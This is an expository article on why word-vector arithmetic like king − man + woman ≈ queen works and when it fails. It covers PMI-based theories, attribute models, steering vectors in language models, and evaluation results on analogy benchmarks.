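# Linear representations in neural networks: why king − man + woman gives queen, and when vector arithmetic fails

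## What does king − man + woman compute?

A neural network that processes language works on numbers, so it first converts each word into a list of hundreds or thousands of values, which are set by training. In 2013 researchers found that if you subtract the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and add those for "woman", the closest other word to the result is "queen". This suggested that a concept like gender might correspond to a direction in the space the lists occupy, so that moving in that direction changes a word's gender but not the rest of its meaning.

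Researchers have since extended the idea from single words to the internal states of large language models. They call it the "linear representation hypothesis", a name that covers several related claims that networks represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method, such as adding a vector to a model's internal state to change what it writes. Whether one fixed vector can do this depends on how the network represents the concept, and the king-queen example is small enough to show why.

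### Words as vectors

A vector is a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) trace the idea of representing word meanings this way to the 1950s, when the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues scored words for pleasantness, intensity and degree of control. "Heartbreak" scored (2.5, 5.7, 3.6) and "cub" scored (6.7, 4.0, 4.2). In the same decade, linguists proposed that words with similar neighbours have similar meanings, which suggests that a word's vector can also be built by counting the words that appear near it. In a body of Wikipedia text, "cherry" has "pie" nearby 442 times, "data" 8 times and "computer" twice. For "information", the same counts are 5, 3,982 and 3,325.

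Count vectors are as long as the vocabulary and consist mostly of zeros. Word2vec, a program developed at Google, learns much shorter vectors. It starts with random vectors and works through a large body of text, moving the vectors for "apricot" and "jam" closer when the two words occur together, and moving "apricot" away from randomly drawn words such as "matrix". The result is an embedding for each word, a vector of perhaps 50 to 1,000 numbers that stays the same in every sentence, so "mouse" has one embedding for both the rodent and the computer device. Jurafsky and Martin note that the individual coordinates have no clear interpretation. If femaleness has a direction in such a space, there is no reason to expect it to line up with any single coordinate.

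To compare two vectors, multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. This is the dot product, a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ, and it tends to be high when both vectors have large values in the same places. It also grows with the length of the vectors, |a| = √(a · a), and in count vectors the frequent words are the long ones. The usual measure of similarity therefore divides the lengths out:

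cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. On the three counts above, cherry and information have a cosine of 0.018, while digital and information, which both often appear near "data" and "computer", have a cosine of 0.996. Cosine depends only on the vectors' directions, and in this field a "direction" means a vector whose length is ignored.

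### The 2013 query

The king-queen example comes from *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), by Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig. Their vectors came from a recurrent neural network, a language model that reads text word by word and carries a running state forward. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues introduced word2vec in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), where they cited king and queen as an earlier finding, although word2vec often gets the credit. They wanted training methods that would preserve such patterns with much less computation, and they showed that the same arithmetic works for grammar, with biggest − big + small giving smallest.

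Later that year, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) reported in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* that Madrid − Spain + France lands nearest to Paris. They described many of these patterns as "linear translations", meaning that adding the same vector to any country should lead to its capital. The method also worked for some phrases once each phrase had its own vector. For example, the expected answer to Montreal Canadiens − Montreal + Toronto is the Toronto Maple Leafs.

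Stated exactly, with v(w) for the embedding of a word w, the query has two steps. First compute a target point:

t = v(king) − v(man) + v(woman)

The method then searches the vocabulary, excluding king, man and woman, and returns the word w with the highest cos(v(w), t). Excluding these three words affects how often the method succeeds.

The search returns the permitted word whose vector is at the smallest angle to the target, which almost never matches an actual word's vector exactly. The search therefore always returns a word, even when nothing in the vocabulary is a good match.

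### Four points on two axes

An invented example makes the geometry visible. Suppose that embeddings had only two coordinates, the first for royalty and the second for femaleness, and that training had produced these values:

| | Not royal | Royal |
|---|---|---|
| Male | man (1, 1) | king (4, 1) |
| Female | woman (1, 3) | queen (4, 3) |

The step from man to woman is (0, 2), and so is the step from king to queen. The four points therefore form a parallelogram (here a rectangle), and king − man + woman is exactly the fourth corner, queen: (4, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 3) = (4, 3).

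Now move queen to (4.5, 2.5), as might happen if texts about queens dwelt a little more on rank and a little less on sex. The target stays at (4, 3), because queen's own vector plays no part in computing it. The word is simply no longer there. The size of the discrepancy is the interaction term:

v(queen) − v(king) − v(woman) + v(man) = (4.5, 2.5) − (4, 1) − (1, 3) + (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5)

Statisticians use "interaction" in the same sense. Two factors in an experiment interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Here the step from male to female is (0, 2) for commoners and (0.5, 1.5) for royals. The interaction term is the difference between these two steps, and it is zero exactly when the four points form a parallelogram.

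The same holds in any number of dimensions. If man is m, king is m + R and woman is m + F, where R is royalty and F is femaleness, then queen is m + R + F + I, where I is the interaction term. The arithmetic computes m + R + F. The three input vectors contain no information about I, so the result is exact only if I is zero, meaning that royalty and femaleness add without interacting.

And yet the query can still return queen. Put two more words in the invented vocabulary, prince at (3, 1) and princess at (3, 3), and compare every candidate with the target (4, 3):

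| Candidate | Position | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|
| queen (moved) | (4.5, 2.5) | 0.991 |
| princess | (3, 3) | 0.990 |
| prince | (3, 1) | 0.949 |

Queen has the highest cosine by less than 0.001. If it were slightly further away, at (4.6, 2.4), its cosine would drop to 0.987 and princess would rank first. But if princess weren't in the vocabulary, queen could be as far away as (5, 2), with an interaction term twice as large as before, and still rank above prince. So getting the correct answer depends partly on how many other words are nearby, which has nothing to do with whether the two attributes add.

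Even a perfect cosine would not show that the interaction term is small. If queen sat at (8, 6), it would lie in the same direction as the target and score 1, but the interaction term would be (4, 3), which is the same length as the target vector. When Mikolov and colleagues tested their word vectors, they counted a question as correct if the closest remaining word was the expected one. This is a reasonable test of whether the method is useful, but it does not measure the interaction term. Word vectors can score high on it even if every parallelogram is somewhat distorted.

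### Activations and steering vectors

Large language models also begin with embeddings but process them further. Most are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin call the standard architecture for such models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Calvin University's teaching notebook *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* explains that the model looks up each token's embedding and then applies a stack of layers. Each layer first mixes in information from other positions in the text, then transforms the vector at each position separately. The notebook's small model produces 13 vectors per token, including the initial embedding and one from each layer.

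An activation is the vector the network holds at a given layer and token position. The embedding of "mouse" is the same in every text, but its activation a few layers later can depend on whether the preceding words were about cheese or keyboards. Papers often don't distinguish the two. Lee and colleagues, for instance, write emb(x) for activations as well, so a reader can easily mistake a result about word embeddings for one about what happens deep inside a model.

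The model turns its last activation into a prediction using a second vector for each token, the unembedding vector. A token's score is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the last activation. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Word2vec also has two vectors for each word, which Mikolov and colleagues call "input" and "output" vectors. In a language model, one could therefore look for a parallelogram among the embeddings, the unembedding vectors, or the activations at any layer.

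A token's score is the dot product of the last activation h and the token's unembedding vector u, so adding a vector v to h changes the score from h · u to h · u + v · u. The change, v · u, is the same for every h. Adding v at an earlier layer may change the score by an amount that depends on the activation there, because the remaining layers are not linear.

Researchers who want to change a model's output usually do add the vector earlier, and they call it a steering vector. It is the counterpart of v(woman) − v(man). To build one, they prepare two sets of prompts that differ in the concept of interest, say polite and rude versions of the same requests. They run both sets through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer and position, and subtract one average from the other:

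s = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

While the model generates text, they add αs to the activation h at that layer, where the number α sets the strength.

The recipes differ in how many examples they use and where they add the result. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two common ones. Activation Addition takes the difference between the activations of a single pair of prompts and adds it at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences over many pairs and adds the average at every position as the model generates. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the mean of the paired differences equals the difference of the two means, so how the prompts are paired doesn't affect the result. Some researchers also rescale the vector. *Compositional Multilingual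 and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reads activations at the last position before the model's reply begins and scales the resulting vector to length 1, so that α alone controls the size of what is added.

The experiments in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) use steering vectors for 500 concepts, mostly in Google's language model Gemma3-27B. To make each vector, the researchers prompt the model to talk about the concept word, take the activation at the last token, and subtract the average activation for 100 unrelated nouns. Each vector has 5,376 entries. In most experiments, they multiply the vector by four and add it at layer 37.

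Averaging over many pairs does not remove the interaction term. In the example with the moved queen, the two steps from male to female, (0, 2) and (0.5, 1.5), average to (0.25, 1.75). Adding that vector to man gives (1.25, 2.75), but woman is at (1, 3), and adding it to king gives (4.25, 2.75), but queen is at (4.5, 2.5). Each result misses by half the interaction term, in opposite directions. No single vector can be right for both pairs, though the average gives the smallest total squared error.

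Steering with a vector adds the same v to every activation, h → h + v, and most papers call this linear steering. An affine map, h → Wh + b, multiplies the activation by a matrix before adding a vector, so the size and direction of the shift can depend on the starting point. With a suitable W and b, an affine map takes man to woman and king to the moved queen exactly. No choice of W and b can reproduce a non-linear map, such as a rule that adds one vector to every point with royalty above 2 and a different vector to all the others.

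## Why do word vectors form parallelograms?

The king-queen arithmetic is exact only if the interaction term is zero, and word2vec isn't trained to make it zero. So if royalty and femaleness add without interacting, the cause must be patterns in the text and how training compresses those patterns into short vectors.

### Equal ratios

Two groups proposed the same explanation in 2014. One was Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning, who built a rival to word2vec called GloVe, and the other was Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg. Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, summarises the idea. Pick any context word x, and let p(x|man) be the share of the words near "man" that are x. For most choices of x,

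p(x|man) / p(x|woman) ≈ p(x|king) / p(x|queen)

The words "sleep", "the" and "food" appear about as often near "man" as near "woman", and about as often near "king" as near "queen", so the man-to-woman and king-to-queen ratios are both close to 1. For "he", "Henry" or "dress", the ratios are further from 1, but they rise or fall together.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that these are the counts of four context words per 10,000 nearby words:

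| Context word | All text | man | woman | king | queen | man ÷ woman | king ÷ queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 40 | 80 | 20 | 160 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| she | 20 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 20 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| crown | 2 | 1 | 1 | 64 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| food | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

"Crown" is 64 times as common near the royal words as near the other two, but the pattern still holds because the last two columns match in every row.

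Now divide each count by the count for all text and take the logarithm. The result is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(w, x) = log [p(x|w) / p(x)]

It is positive when x is more common near w than elsewhere and negative when x is rarer there. With logarithms to base 2, the four words have these values:

| | he | she | crown | food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| woman | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
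| king | 2 | −2 | 5 | −1 |
| queen | 0 | 0 | 5 | −1 |

If you treat each row as a vector, king − man + woman is (0, 0, 5, −1), which is exactly queen's vector. This works because logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences. With the raw counts, the same arithmetic gives 160 − 80 + 20 = 100 for "he", but queen's count is 40.

The interaction term at context word x is log(first ratio / second ratio), so it is zero when the two ratios are equal. If "he" occurred 80 times near "queen" instead of 40, the king-queen ratio would drop to 2 and the interaction term would be 1 in the coordinate for "he".

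Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, used long word vectors with one entry for every context word, and the arithmetic worked on them too. So the effect doesn't require a neural network. They also showed that the query is equivalent to searching for a word close to king, close to woman and far from man, with the three similarities combined into one score. The search could therefore return "queen" even if the vectors formed nothing like a parallelogram.

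### How word2vec inherits the pattern

Word2vec's vectors have a few hundred entries, while the PMI rows have tens of thousands. Levy and Goldberg found the connection between them in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, which analysed the version of word2vec called skip-gram with negative sampling. This version gives each word w two vectors, v(w) for w as the target word and c(w) for w as a context word.

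For every real pair of neighbouring words, the program draws k random context words to make fake pairs. The best possible value of the dot product v(w) · c(x) is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is real. Real pairs occur at a rate of p(w, x) and fake ones at a rate of k p(w) p(x), so at the optimum

v(w) · c(x) = log [p(w, x) / (k p(w) p(x))] = PMI(w, x) − log k

Training therefore amounts to factorising the table of PMI values, shifted by a constant, into short vectors whose dot products reproduce the shifted table. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) points out that the constant does not affect analogies, because queen − king − woman + man adds two vectors and subtracts two, so the shifts cancel. They do not cancel in a plain sum such as man + royal, so such sums should be less accurate.

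If the dot products match the table exactly, equal ratios guarantee a parallelogram. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) gives a short proof. Let I be the interaction term of the four short vectors. Its dot product with c(x) is the interaction term of the PMI rows at x, which is zero when the ratios match. If this holds for every context word and the context vectors span the space, then I must be zero. The same argument in reverse shows that an exact parallelogram implies equal ratios. Pennington and colleagues had designed GloVe around this correspondence but had offered it only as a conjecture.

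Matching the PMI table exactly isn't feasible. *RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) uses a Wikipedia vocabulary of 68,430 words, which gives a PMI table with 4.7 billion entries. Two 300-number vectors per word contain only about 41 million numbers, so most of the table's detail is lost.

Additive relations can survive this compression. If you choose the short vectors by ordinary least squares, keeping the context vectors fixed, each word's vector is a linear function of its PMI row, so any parallelogram among the rows remains an exact parallelogram among the short vectors. Word2vec's compression isn't linear, but Allen and Hospedales assume that it preserves addition well enough.

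Compression loses whatever part of a row the context vectors cannot represent. This can hide an interaction, because four rows that do not form a parallelogram can be compressed into short vectors that do. The method of compression also matters. Levy and Goldberg found that word2vec still did better on analogy questions than singular value decomposition, a standard way of compressing a table that gives every entry equal weight. They conjectured that word2vec did better because it gives more weight to errors on frequent pairs.

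### Why compression errors don't ruin the answer

The compression introduces enough error that we need to explain why vector arithmetic still works. When Arora and colleagues fitted vectors directly to the PMI values, the average error was 17% per entry. Scoring a candidate answer involves six dot products, and the best candidate typically beats the runner-up by less than the approximation error, so the errors could in principle change the answer.

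The explanation Arora and colleagues offer begins with a simplified model of how people produce text. A "discourse" vector represents the current topic and drifts slowly through space. At each step, the probability of the next word being w is proportional to exp(c · v(w)), where c is the discourse vector. They also assume that the word vectors are isotropic, meaning that they spread evenly in all directions. From this they derive

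PMI(w, x) ≈ v(w) · v(x) / d

where d is the number of dimensions. Levy and Goldberg's argument only covers vectors that can be as long as necessary, so it doesn't explain why a few hundred numbers per word should be enough. This derivation does.

The errors may shrink because v(king) − v(queen) has to satisfy one equation for each context word, in which its dot product with that word's vector is close to d times the logarithm of the ratio. The Wikipedia vocabulary gives 68,430 of these noisy equations for a few hundred unknowns, so the errors largely average out, as they do when fitting a line through thousands of scattered points. Arora and colleagues prove that the relative error shrinks by a factor of about √(d/n), where n is the number of words. For d = 300 with this vocabulary, that is roughly one fifteenth, ignoring constants.

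This would explain the old finding that vectors with fewer dimensions do better at analogies. Arora and colleagues think the common explanation, that smaller models generalise better, is a fallacy because training doesn't involve analogies, so there is no reason for a smaller model to be better at them.

The argument assumes that the ratios are equal apart from noise, and averaging removes only errors unrelated to the main directions in which word vectors vary. If texts about queens consistently discuss marriage more than texts about kings do, by a margin that doesn't apply to women and men in general, the resulting interaction is a real pattern in the data and averaging won't remove it.

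The assumption of isotropy is also disputed. Arora and colleagues tested it by comparing how far the vectors spread in an average direction with how far they spread in the narrowest one. The ratio would be 1 for perfectly isotropic vectors. For skip-gram it was 3.1, which they consider close enough. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues disagree in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025). Perfect isotropy would require all the important directions in the PMI table to carry equal weight, but for Wikipedia text the weights vary widely. Allen and Hospedales object to a different simplification, the use of a single vector for each word. They show that a typical PMI table cannot be the product of one set of vectors with itself, so word2vec's two sets must differ.

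### Paraphrases

None of this explains why the ratios should match for words that people consider analogous. Allen and Hospedales try to connect the statistics to meaning through paraphrase. A word paraphrases a set of words if the words near it have roughly the same probabilities as the words near passages that contain the whole set. For example, "king" might paraphrase {man, royal}. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (Allen, 2022) gives US + currency = dollar as another example.

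Sets can paraphrase each other too. On this account, "man is to king as woman is to queen" means that {woman, king} and {man, queen} have similar surroundings. Allen and Hospedales then split the gap between queen and king − man + woman into three parts. At each context word x, the gap in PMI is

paraphrase error + conditional independence error − independence error

The paraphrase error is the mismatch between the two sets' surroundings:

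log [p(x|man, queen) / p(x|woman, king)]

The conditional independence error involves how strongly the words in each set go together when x is nearby. For "woman" and "king" this is

log [p(woman, king|x) / (p(woman|x) p(king|x))]

and the error is this value minus the corresponding value for "man" and "queen". The independence error is the same comparison without x, so it measures how strongly the words in each set go together in the text as a whole.

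Suppose the paraphrase is perfect and x is "marriage". Near that word, "woman" and "king" occur together four times as often as they would if they were independent, but "man" and "queen" only twice as often. In the text overall, the words in each set occur together twice as often as they would if they were independent. With logarithms to base 2, the paraphrase error is 0, the conditional independence error is 2 − 1 = 1 and the independence error is 1 − 1 = 0. The total error is 1, so queen differs from king − man + woman by 1 in the "marriage" coordinate even though the paraphrase is perfect.

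The formula is an identity that holds for any four words, even unrelated ones, so it explains the parallelogram only if the errors are small. In an analogy, the paraphrase error is small by definition, but the other two need not be. Allen and Hospedales argue that these two should tend to cancel because each is a difference between two similar quantities. A sum like man + royal has no such offsetting pairs, so its errors can cancel only by chance. Allen and Hospedales plot the king-queen example on a small corpus, where the three errors add up to less for "queen" than for the other candidates. Ethayarajh and colleagues criticize them for providing no systematic evidence beyond this, which seems fair.

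### A condition on distances

Ethayarajh and colleagues wanted a condition that anyone could check by counting words. They define the "co-occurrence shifted PMI" of two words as

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

and show that, under idealised assumptions, the squared distance between the two words' vectors falls in a straight line as csPMI rises. Opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths. So if the king-queen arithmetic is exact, "king" and "queen" must have the same csPMI as "man" and "woman", and "king" and "man" must have the same csPMI as "queen" and "woman".

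Allen and Hospedales noted that the original proof relied on equal lengths, which do not guarantee a parallelogram. The revised version also requires the four points to lie in one plane. These conditions are necessary for a parallelogram but not quite sufficient. For example, the step from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is as long as the step from (3, 1) to (4, 0), and the two starting points are as far apart as the two end points, but the steps point in different directions. The proof about equal ratios does not have this problem.

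The assumptions are strong. The factorisation has to be exact, every word has to appear near itself with the same probability, and each word's context vector has to be a rescaled copy of its main vector. The last assumption conflicts with Allen and Hospedales's finding that the two sets of vectors differ. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that the conditions are idealised. The fit to real data is loose, with a correlation of 0.50 between squared distance and negative csPMI across random word pairs from Wikipedia. The measure is better at predicting which relations the arithmetic will fail on. Across 14 types of analogy, the arithmetic succeeded less often when csPMI varied more from pair to pair, with a correlation of −0.70.

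### Words as bundles of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues argue that the ratios would be equal in text where each word is a set of attributes, and each attribute affects which words appear near the word independently of the others.

In their model, every word has d attributes, such as whether it is royal and whether it is female or male, each with the value +1 or −1. Each attribute k has a strength s_k between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, where the two values are equally common, the model takes the rate at which two words would co-occur by chance and multiplies it by 1 + s_k for each attribute on which they match and by 1 − s_k for each attribute on which they differ.

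In an example with only the words "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", royalty might have a strength of 0.5 and gender a strength of 0.2. "King" and "queen" share royalty but differ in gender, so they co-occur 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as chance predicts. "King" and "woman" differ in both, so their figure is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The ratios match because changing a word from male to female changes only the gender factor, which doesn't depend on whether the word is royal. This model explains why the ratios are equal, while the other accounts assume that they are or prove what follows if they are.

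Korchinski and colleagues get word vectors by breaking the co-occurrence table down into eigenvectors. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every word, and adding up the eigenvectors' contributions, each weighted by its eigenvalue, rebuilds the table. Keeping only the K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues gives the best K-dimensional approximation of the table, as measured by squared error. A word's vector lists the word's number in each of these K eigenvectors, multiplied by the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

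With four words there are four patterns. For the strengths above, their eigenvalues are 4, 2, 0.8 and 0.4, and the vectors are:

| | Constant | Royalty | Gender | Royalty × gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −0.71 | −0.45 | 0.32 |
| woman | 1 | −0.71 | 0.45 | −0.32 |
| king | 1 | 0.71 | −0.45 | −0.32 |
| queen | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

If you keep two dimensions, "man" and "woman" have the same vector, and so do "king" and "queen", because the gender pattern has been dropped. With three dimensions, the four words form an exact parallelogram. Adding the fourth dimension breaks the parallelogram because that column depends on the product of the two attributes. Its interaction term is 1.26, larger than the 0.89 difference between male and female in the gender column. In four dimensions, king − man + woman is closer to "king" (a distance of 1.10) than to "queen" (1.26).

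So adding dimensions helps at first and then hurts. How soon it hurts depends on the attributes' strengths. If the strengths are all small and similar, single-attribute patterns have larger eigenvalues than any of the product patterns, and an embedding of the right size will contain only those single-attribute patterns. If the strengths vary, the two kinds are interleaved when ranked by eigenvalue. For example, the product of two attributes with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 has a strength of 0.72, so the vectors pick up this distortion before they pick up a single attribute with a strength of 0.1.

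Using PMI avoids the problem. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each entry in the PMI table is a sum of separate contributions from each attribute. The product patterns vanish, leaving only the constant and the d attribute patterns. Every word's vector is therefore an affine function of its attributes, and the parallelograms are exact however strong or uneven the attributes are. Adding dimensions doesn't change this, because the extra ones contribute nothing.

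### Noise, missing words and missing pairs

Real text is much messier than this, so Korchinski and colleagues tested the model by adding random noise to every entry in the PMI table. An attribute affects the whole table consistently, so its eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of words, while the largest eigenvalue produced by random noise grows only with the square root of that number. In a large vocabulary, the attributes therefore have larger eigenvalues than the noise, and analogies start to fail only when K is high enough to include many of the noise patterns.

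The model also assumes that every combination of attributes has a word, which is false. With 12 attributes, that would take 4,096 words. Korchinski and colleagues deleted 85% of the words at random, which removes more than 97% of the table, and the analogies still worked well as long as K was at least 12. This works because the remaining words still far outnumber the attributes. But the experiment doesn't cover gaps that follow a pattern, as they do in real languages. English, for example, has separate words for male and female monarchs but not for male and female dentists.

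To test the model on real text, they built vectors for 10,000 words from Wikipedia co-occurrences and tried them on the 19,544 analogy questions that Mikolov and colleagues compiled. As the model predicts, vectors based on the logarithm of the ratios did better than those based on the raw ratios. Accuracy with the logarithm rose with the number of dimensions and then levelled off.

In 2020, Hsiao-Yu Chiang, Jose Camacho-Collados and Zachary Pardos showed that the arithmetic still works after you remove from the training text the places where the two words of an analogy pair, such as "king" and "queen", occur together. Korchinski and colleagues repeated this for one family of analogies at a time by blanking out the matching entries in the Wikipedia table, and accuracy barely fell. The invented example shows why, since it used counts for "he", "she", "crown" and "food", not how often "king"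 occurs near "queen". In the Wikipedia table, the direction from male to female comes from thousands of other context words, and the deleted entries are a tiny fraction of the total.

This result is hard to explain with the csPMI condition, which depends on how often "king" and "queen" occur near each other. Once those co-occurrences are removed, the pair's csPMI no longer has a finite value, but the vectors hardly change. This suggests that matching csPMI values accompany a parallelogram but don't produce it. It doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the vectors reproduce every entry of the table exactly.

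These Wikipedia experiments test the model's consequences but not its central assumption, that attributes act independently. Other mechanisms might produce the same results. Still, Korchinski and colleagues explain more of the known facts than earlier accounts do, with fewer assumptions about geometry. They suggest that the statistics of language also help explain linear structure in large language models. Other researchers have proved a related theorem about next-token prediction in these models.

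### Relations that should fail

If word vectors form a parallelogram only when a relation changes a word's context in the same way for every pair, we can predict where the arithmetic will fail.

Words with several meanings may not form parallelograms, because the ratios then depend partly on senses unrelated to the analogy. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of open : closed and high : low, which makes sense to a reader but probably won't hold among the vectors because all four words are so ambiguous. Korchinski and colleagues note that their model leaves out ambiguous words such as "bank".

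Vector arithmetic should also work poorly for rare word pairs, because a few chance occurrences can change their statistics a lot and because word2vec reproduces those statistics less accurately. Ethayarajh and colleagues use this to explain why the arithmetic usually finds a country's capital but almost never its currency. In Wikipedia, the median country-currency pair co-occurs only 19 times, compared with more than 3,000 times for well-known countries and their capitals.

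But currencies have another problem that more data wouldn't solve. Adding the same vector to two different points can't give the same result. Canada and Australia both use a dollar, so if adding one vector to each country gave exactly "dollar", the two countries would need identical vectors. The same applies to any relation in which several words share an answer.

Relations that run in both directions can't be constant nonzero shifts, for a similar reason. If adding r takes each word to its synonym, adding r again should take you back to the first word, so 2r = 0 and r must be zero. Seven steps through the days of the week also lead back to the start, so "the next day" can't be a constant nonzero shift either.

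Some attributes also interact. If being female changes the surroundings of a royal word differently from those of a non-royal one, the parallelogram won't be exact, even with more text or a better factorisation. Korchinski and colleagues say their model doesn't capture attributes arranged in a hierarchy. For example, the ability to fly is a useful distinction among birds but has little meaning for a verb.

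## How often does the arithmetic give the right word?

Arithmetic on good word vectors gives the right word for about four in five questions on the most widely used analogy test, compiled by Mikolov and colleagues. The questions cover 14 relations, such as plurals, comparatives and capital cities, and all have the form "man is to woman as king is to what?" In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) trained GloVe on about five billion words of text. It scored 80.4% on these questions and 28.5% on a broader test they built.

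A correct answer depends partly on which words the search may return and on how close "king" and "queen" already were, so neither figure measures how often the four words form a parallelogram.

### Leaving out the input words

The search skips the three input words, so the query never returns "king". Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, dropped this rule for a set of word2vec vectors. The nearest word was then the starting word (here "king") in 93% of questions and the word in the position of "woman" in another 5%, leaving at most 2% for the right answer. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, found that dropping the rule reduced accuracy less for GloVe vectors with 300 numbers each, from 71.85% to 19.42%.

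Most programs first rescale every word vector to length 1, so the word with the highest cosine is also the nearest. The target is king plus the step from man to woman, called the offset, so its distance from king is the length of the offset. Its distance from queen is the length of the interaction term. If the search may return "king", it can return "queen" only if the interaction term is shorter than the offset. In the invented example with the moved queen, the interaction term was about a third as long as the offset (0.71 against 2). Linzen's result suggests that in real embeddings it is usually longer than the offset.

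Schluter suggests a simpler explanation, that the two words of a pair are so similar that subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, say much the same. But Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, show that this can't be the reason. Offsets have similar lengths, so if the offset from man to woman were tiny, the one from king to queen would be tiny too, and adding a tiny offset to king would be enough to reach queen. In word2vec, the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves, but they point in different directions. Adding one pair's offset to another pair's starting word therefore gives a point far from any word, and the starting word is still the closest.

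Linzen accepts that a person answering the question would also rule out the input words, but argues that building this exclusion rule into the search makes the search's success weaker evidence about the geometry. The rule also makes some questions impossible to answer correctly. Rogers and colleagues give the example "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", where the answer is "white", which the search cannot return.

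### Baselines that ignore part of the query

Once "king" is out of the running, the nearest remaining word could be "queen" whatever the offset is. To see how often this happens, Linzen compared the full query with simpler ones, excluding the input words each time. One ignores "man" and returns the word closest to king + woman. Another ignores both "man" and "woman" and returns the nearest neighbour of "king". These are the overall scores for three sets of word2vec vectors, which differ in how many words on each side count as a word's context:

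| Context words on each side | Full query | Ignoring "man" | "King" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 | 58% | 32% | 25% |

The offset clearly helps, but it helps the lowest-scoring vectors most. The embedding with the highest accuracy may therefore not be the one with the most consistent offsets.

The baselines vary a lot between relations. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone is correct 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it is correct 45% of the time. So a high score on plurals mostly shows that "bananas" is close to "banana". The baselines do poorly on superlatives such as "worst", so success on those is better evidence for a shared offset.

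Linzen also ran each question backwards. If the offset from city to state is consistent, reversing it should work equally well, but accuracy fell from 69% to 17%. This is partly because a state has many cities, so the reversed question has no single right answer. However, accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals, where countries and capitals match one to one. Across relations, the changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with the changes in the nearest-neighbour baseline, so the neighbourhood around the starting word accounts for much of the difference.

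### Forty relations instead of fourteen

The older test is also unbalanced. Two of its 14 categories cover the same relation between countries and capitals, and they make up 57% of the questions about meaning. *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016) reports a score of 79.6% for GloVe when every question counts equally, but 67.8% when every relation counts equally.

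Gladkova and colleagues designed the Bigger Analogy Test Set, or BATS, to correct this. It has 40 relations, ten of each of four types, with 50 word pairs per relation. Where several answers are reasonable, it counts them all as correct, so "dog" can be either a mammal or a canine. The grammatical relations exclude words that can be more than one part of speech, such as "walks", which can be a noun or a verb. Scores on BATS are much lower, even though these choices should make the questions easier.

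Rogers and colleagues ran BATS on the GloVe vectors that Pennington and colleagues had released, with and without the exclusion rule:

| Type of relation | Example | Inputs excluded | Inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | strong : stronger | 59.5% | 10.5% |
| Facts about the world | Athens : Greece | 26.3% | 10.8% |
| Relations between meanings | sofa : couch | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| Word formation | able : unable | 8.2% | 0.3% |
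| All | | 26.1% | 6.0% |

Accuracy varies even more between individual relations. Gladkova and colleagues made vectors by compressing a PMI table with singular value decomposition. With three context words on each side, these vectors scored 77% on capitals and 71% on regular plurals, but 2% on young animals (cat : kitten) and 0% on animal shelters (fox : den), members and groups (player : team), and words ending in "-less". They scored 25% on male-female pairs, the relation in the king-queen example.

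Synonyms scored 16%, even though synonymy can't be a constant nonzero shift. The correct answers presumably come from synonyms whose vectors are close together. Closeness can also cause errors. For "cherry is to red as potato is to what?", arithmetic on these vectors tends to give "potatoes" instead of "brown".

### Close pairs are easier

Rogers and colleagues sorted the BATS questions by how similar the starting word and the correct answer were. With GloVe, accuracy was 1.3% when the two words' cosine similarity was below 0.1, 29.7% when it was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 85.5% when it was between 0.8 and 0.9. Word2vec followed the same pattern.

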